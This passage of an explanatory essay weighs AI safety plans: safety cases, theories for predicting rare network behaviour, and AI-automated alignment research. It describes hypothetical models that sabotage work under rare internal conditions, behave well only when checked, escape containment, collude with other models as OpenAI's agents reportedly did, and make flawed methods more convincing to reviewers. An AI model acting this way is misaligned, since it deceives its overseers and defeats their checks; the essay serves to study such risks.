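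OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. Before a training run began, reviewers would write down how it might go wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would each have a veto, and that those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. But all of these managers would still work for the company that wanted to train the model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, which could add outside scrutiny if it has enough independence and access.

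Mowshowitz thinks using the guidelines fully would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He distrusts arguments that list the dangers and deal with them one by one. He also wants companies to investigate every attempt at misconduct, including those that a barrier stopped or that the model gave up for tactical reasons. This would give companies much better early warning, because they could learn from attempts before one succeeded.

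Existing companies can write safety cases, which set out what evidence staff should collect. Whether a company could recover from a mistake in a safety case depends on the system, since it can stop a contained training run but may not be able to stop a superintelligence that has escaped. The claim that a safety case leaves out no important danger will always be a judgement. Developers could publish a count of how often approved runs led to incidents in ways their safety cases had not mentioned. If such incidents continued after developers had corrected earlier cases, they should stop using safety cases to justify going ahead.

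### Theories that fit neural networks

Better theory could help developers calculate some of what they now have to assume. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is looking for ways to use a network's internal workings to estimate how often it will do something too rare to appear in tests.

Suppose a model sabotages its work only when two internal conditions occur together, and each occurs in one case in a thousand. If nothing suggests that the conditions are connected, a researcher can provisionally estimate the rate of sabotage at one in a million. Observing that rate directly would take millions of tests. If the researcher then finds that the second condition nearly always accompanies the first, the estimate rises to almost one in a thousand.

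In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Their methods did better than ordinary random testing, but those that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did less well than those that searched for inputs that would trigger the rare output. The rare outputs were particular words, which are much easier to define than sabotage.

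Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with which of several solutions a network will learn. In a simplified version, each solution has a score of nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error on them, and λ measures the solution's effective complexity. The network tends to learn the solution with the lowest score.

Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a λ of 50 but an average error that is lower by 0.001. With 100,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 100 points from its accuracy but loses about 460 for its extra complexity, so learning favours the simple one. With a million examples, the complicated solution gains 1,000 and loses about 550, so learning favours it instead. The switch happens at about 530,000 examples.

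A developer would want to know about such a change if the simple solution was "follow the rules" and the complicated one was "follow the rules unless nobody can check". Nobody can yet identify solutions like these in a large model and measure their λ. The formula also describes an idealised learner with plenty of data, and companies train their models differently. But researchers have used estimates of λ to find distinct stages in the training of small networks, so they can compare parts of the theory with observations.

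Ngo is looking for a broader theory of agents. In 2025 he proposed treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. Because language models' motives vary with the situation, this might suit them better than theories of an agent with one fixed goal. The proposal is not yet precise enough to predict what a particular network will do.

All this research is easy to start, and a wrong result about a small network does little harm. But a company can't use it to decide what to do if the next model is ready before the theory is, so a safety plan based on it also needs a halt or pause in development. It also depends on regularities in small networks holding in much larger ones. If the theories keep predicting new models' behaviour no better than extending the trend from earlier models does, their supporters should stop relying on them for safety.

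### AI systems that do alignment research

Some researchers hope AI will solve alignment for them. In 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human, then disbanded the team the next year. Scher and colleagues say automation is still a key focus for Anthropic's alignment scientists. Many copies of an automated researcher could work at once, so they might complete years of research during a short pause.

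Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do the research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous if misaligned. People would need either an aligned AI or a way to get useful work from a misaligned one, and Scher and colleagues see little reason to be confident of either.

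Even useful and honest work would need checking. A fairly simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, no matter who wrote the proof. People can test a method for finding hidden faults on models where they have planted faults themselves. But there is no such test for a claim that a training method will still work on a system far more capable than any that exists.

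Researchers have studied smaller versions of the problem by using questions whose answers they know. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on error-prone answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some adjustments, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than the weaker model. The method worked considerably less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real alignment work.

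In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This suggests that people can sometimes judge arguments about things they can't examine themselves. But the debaters could quote the story, which contained the correct answers, and a debate about a future superintelligence would have no such text.

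Weak checking matters more when AI produces many ideas. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which ten would work. If reviewers accept nine of the ten good methods and a tenth of the 990 bad ones (99), only one in 12 accepted methods works. If the AI systems learn to make bad methods more convincing and reviewers accept three-tenths of them, the figure falls to one in 34.

Other AI systems could help with the reviewing, and OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models attack its containment. It is easy to confirm that a model has escaped, but models' opinions about an untestable method would be harder to trust, since similar models may share the same mistakes or cooperate with one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company itself is concerned that people may struggle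 to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it.

Human specialists would therefore have to judge the most important claims, with help from AI they could only partly trust. They could practise on past questions whose answers were unknown at the time, and on research with deliberate errors. These exercises would reveal some failures early, and people could discard a bad idea if nobody had used it to train a dangerous system. If reviewers in these trials accepted wrong research almost as often as right research, or did worse with each new generation of models, companies should stop relying on AI to solve alignment before they build superintelligence.
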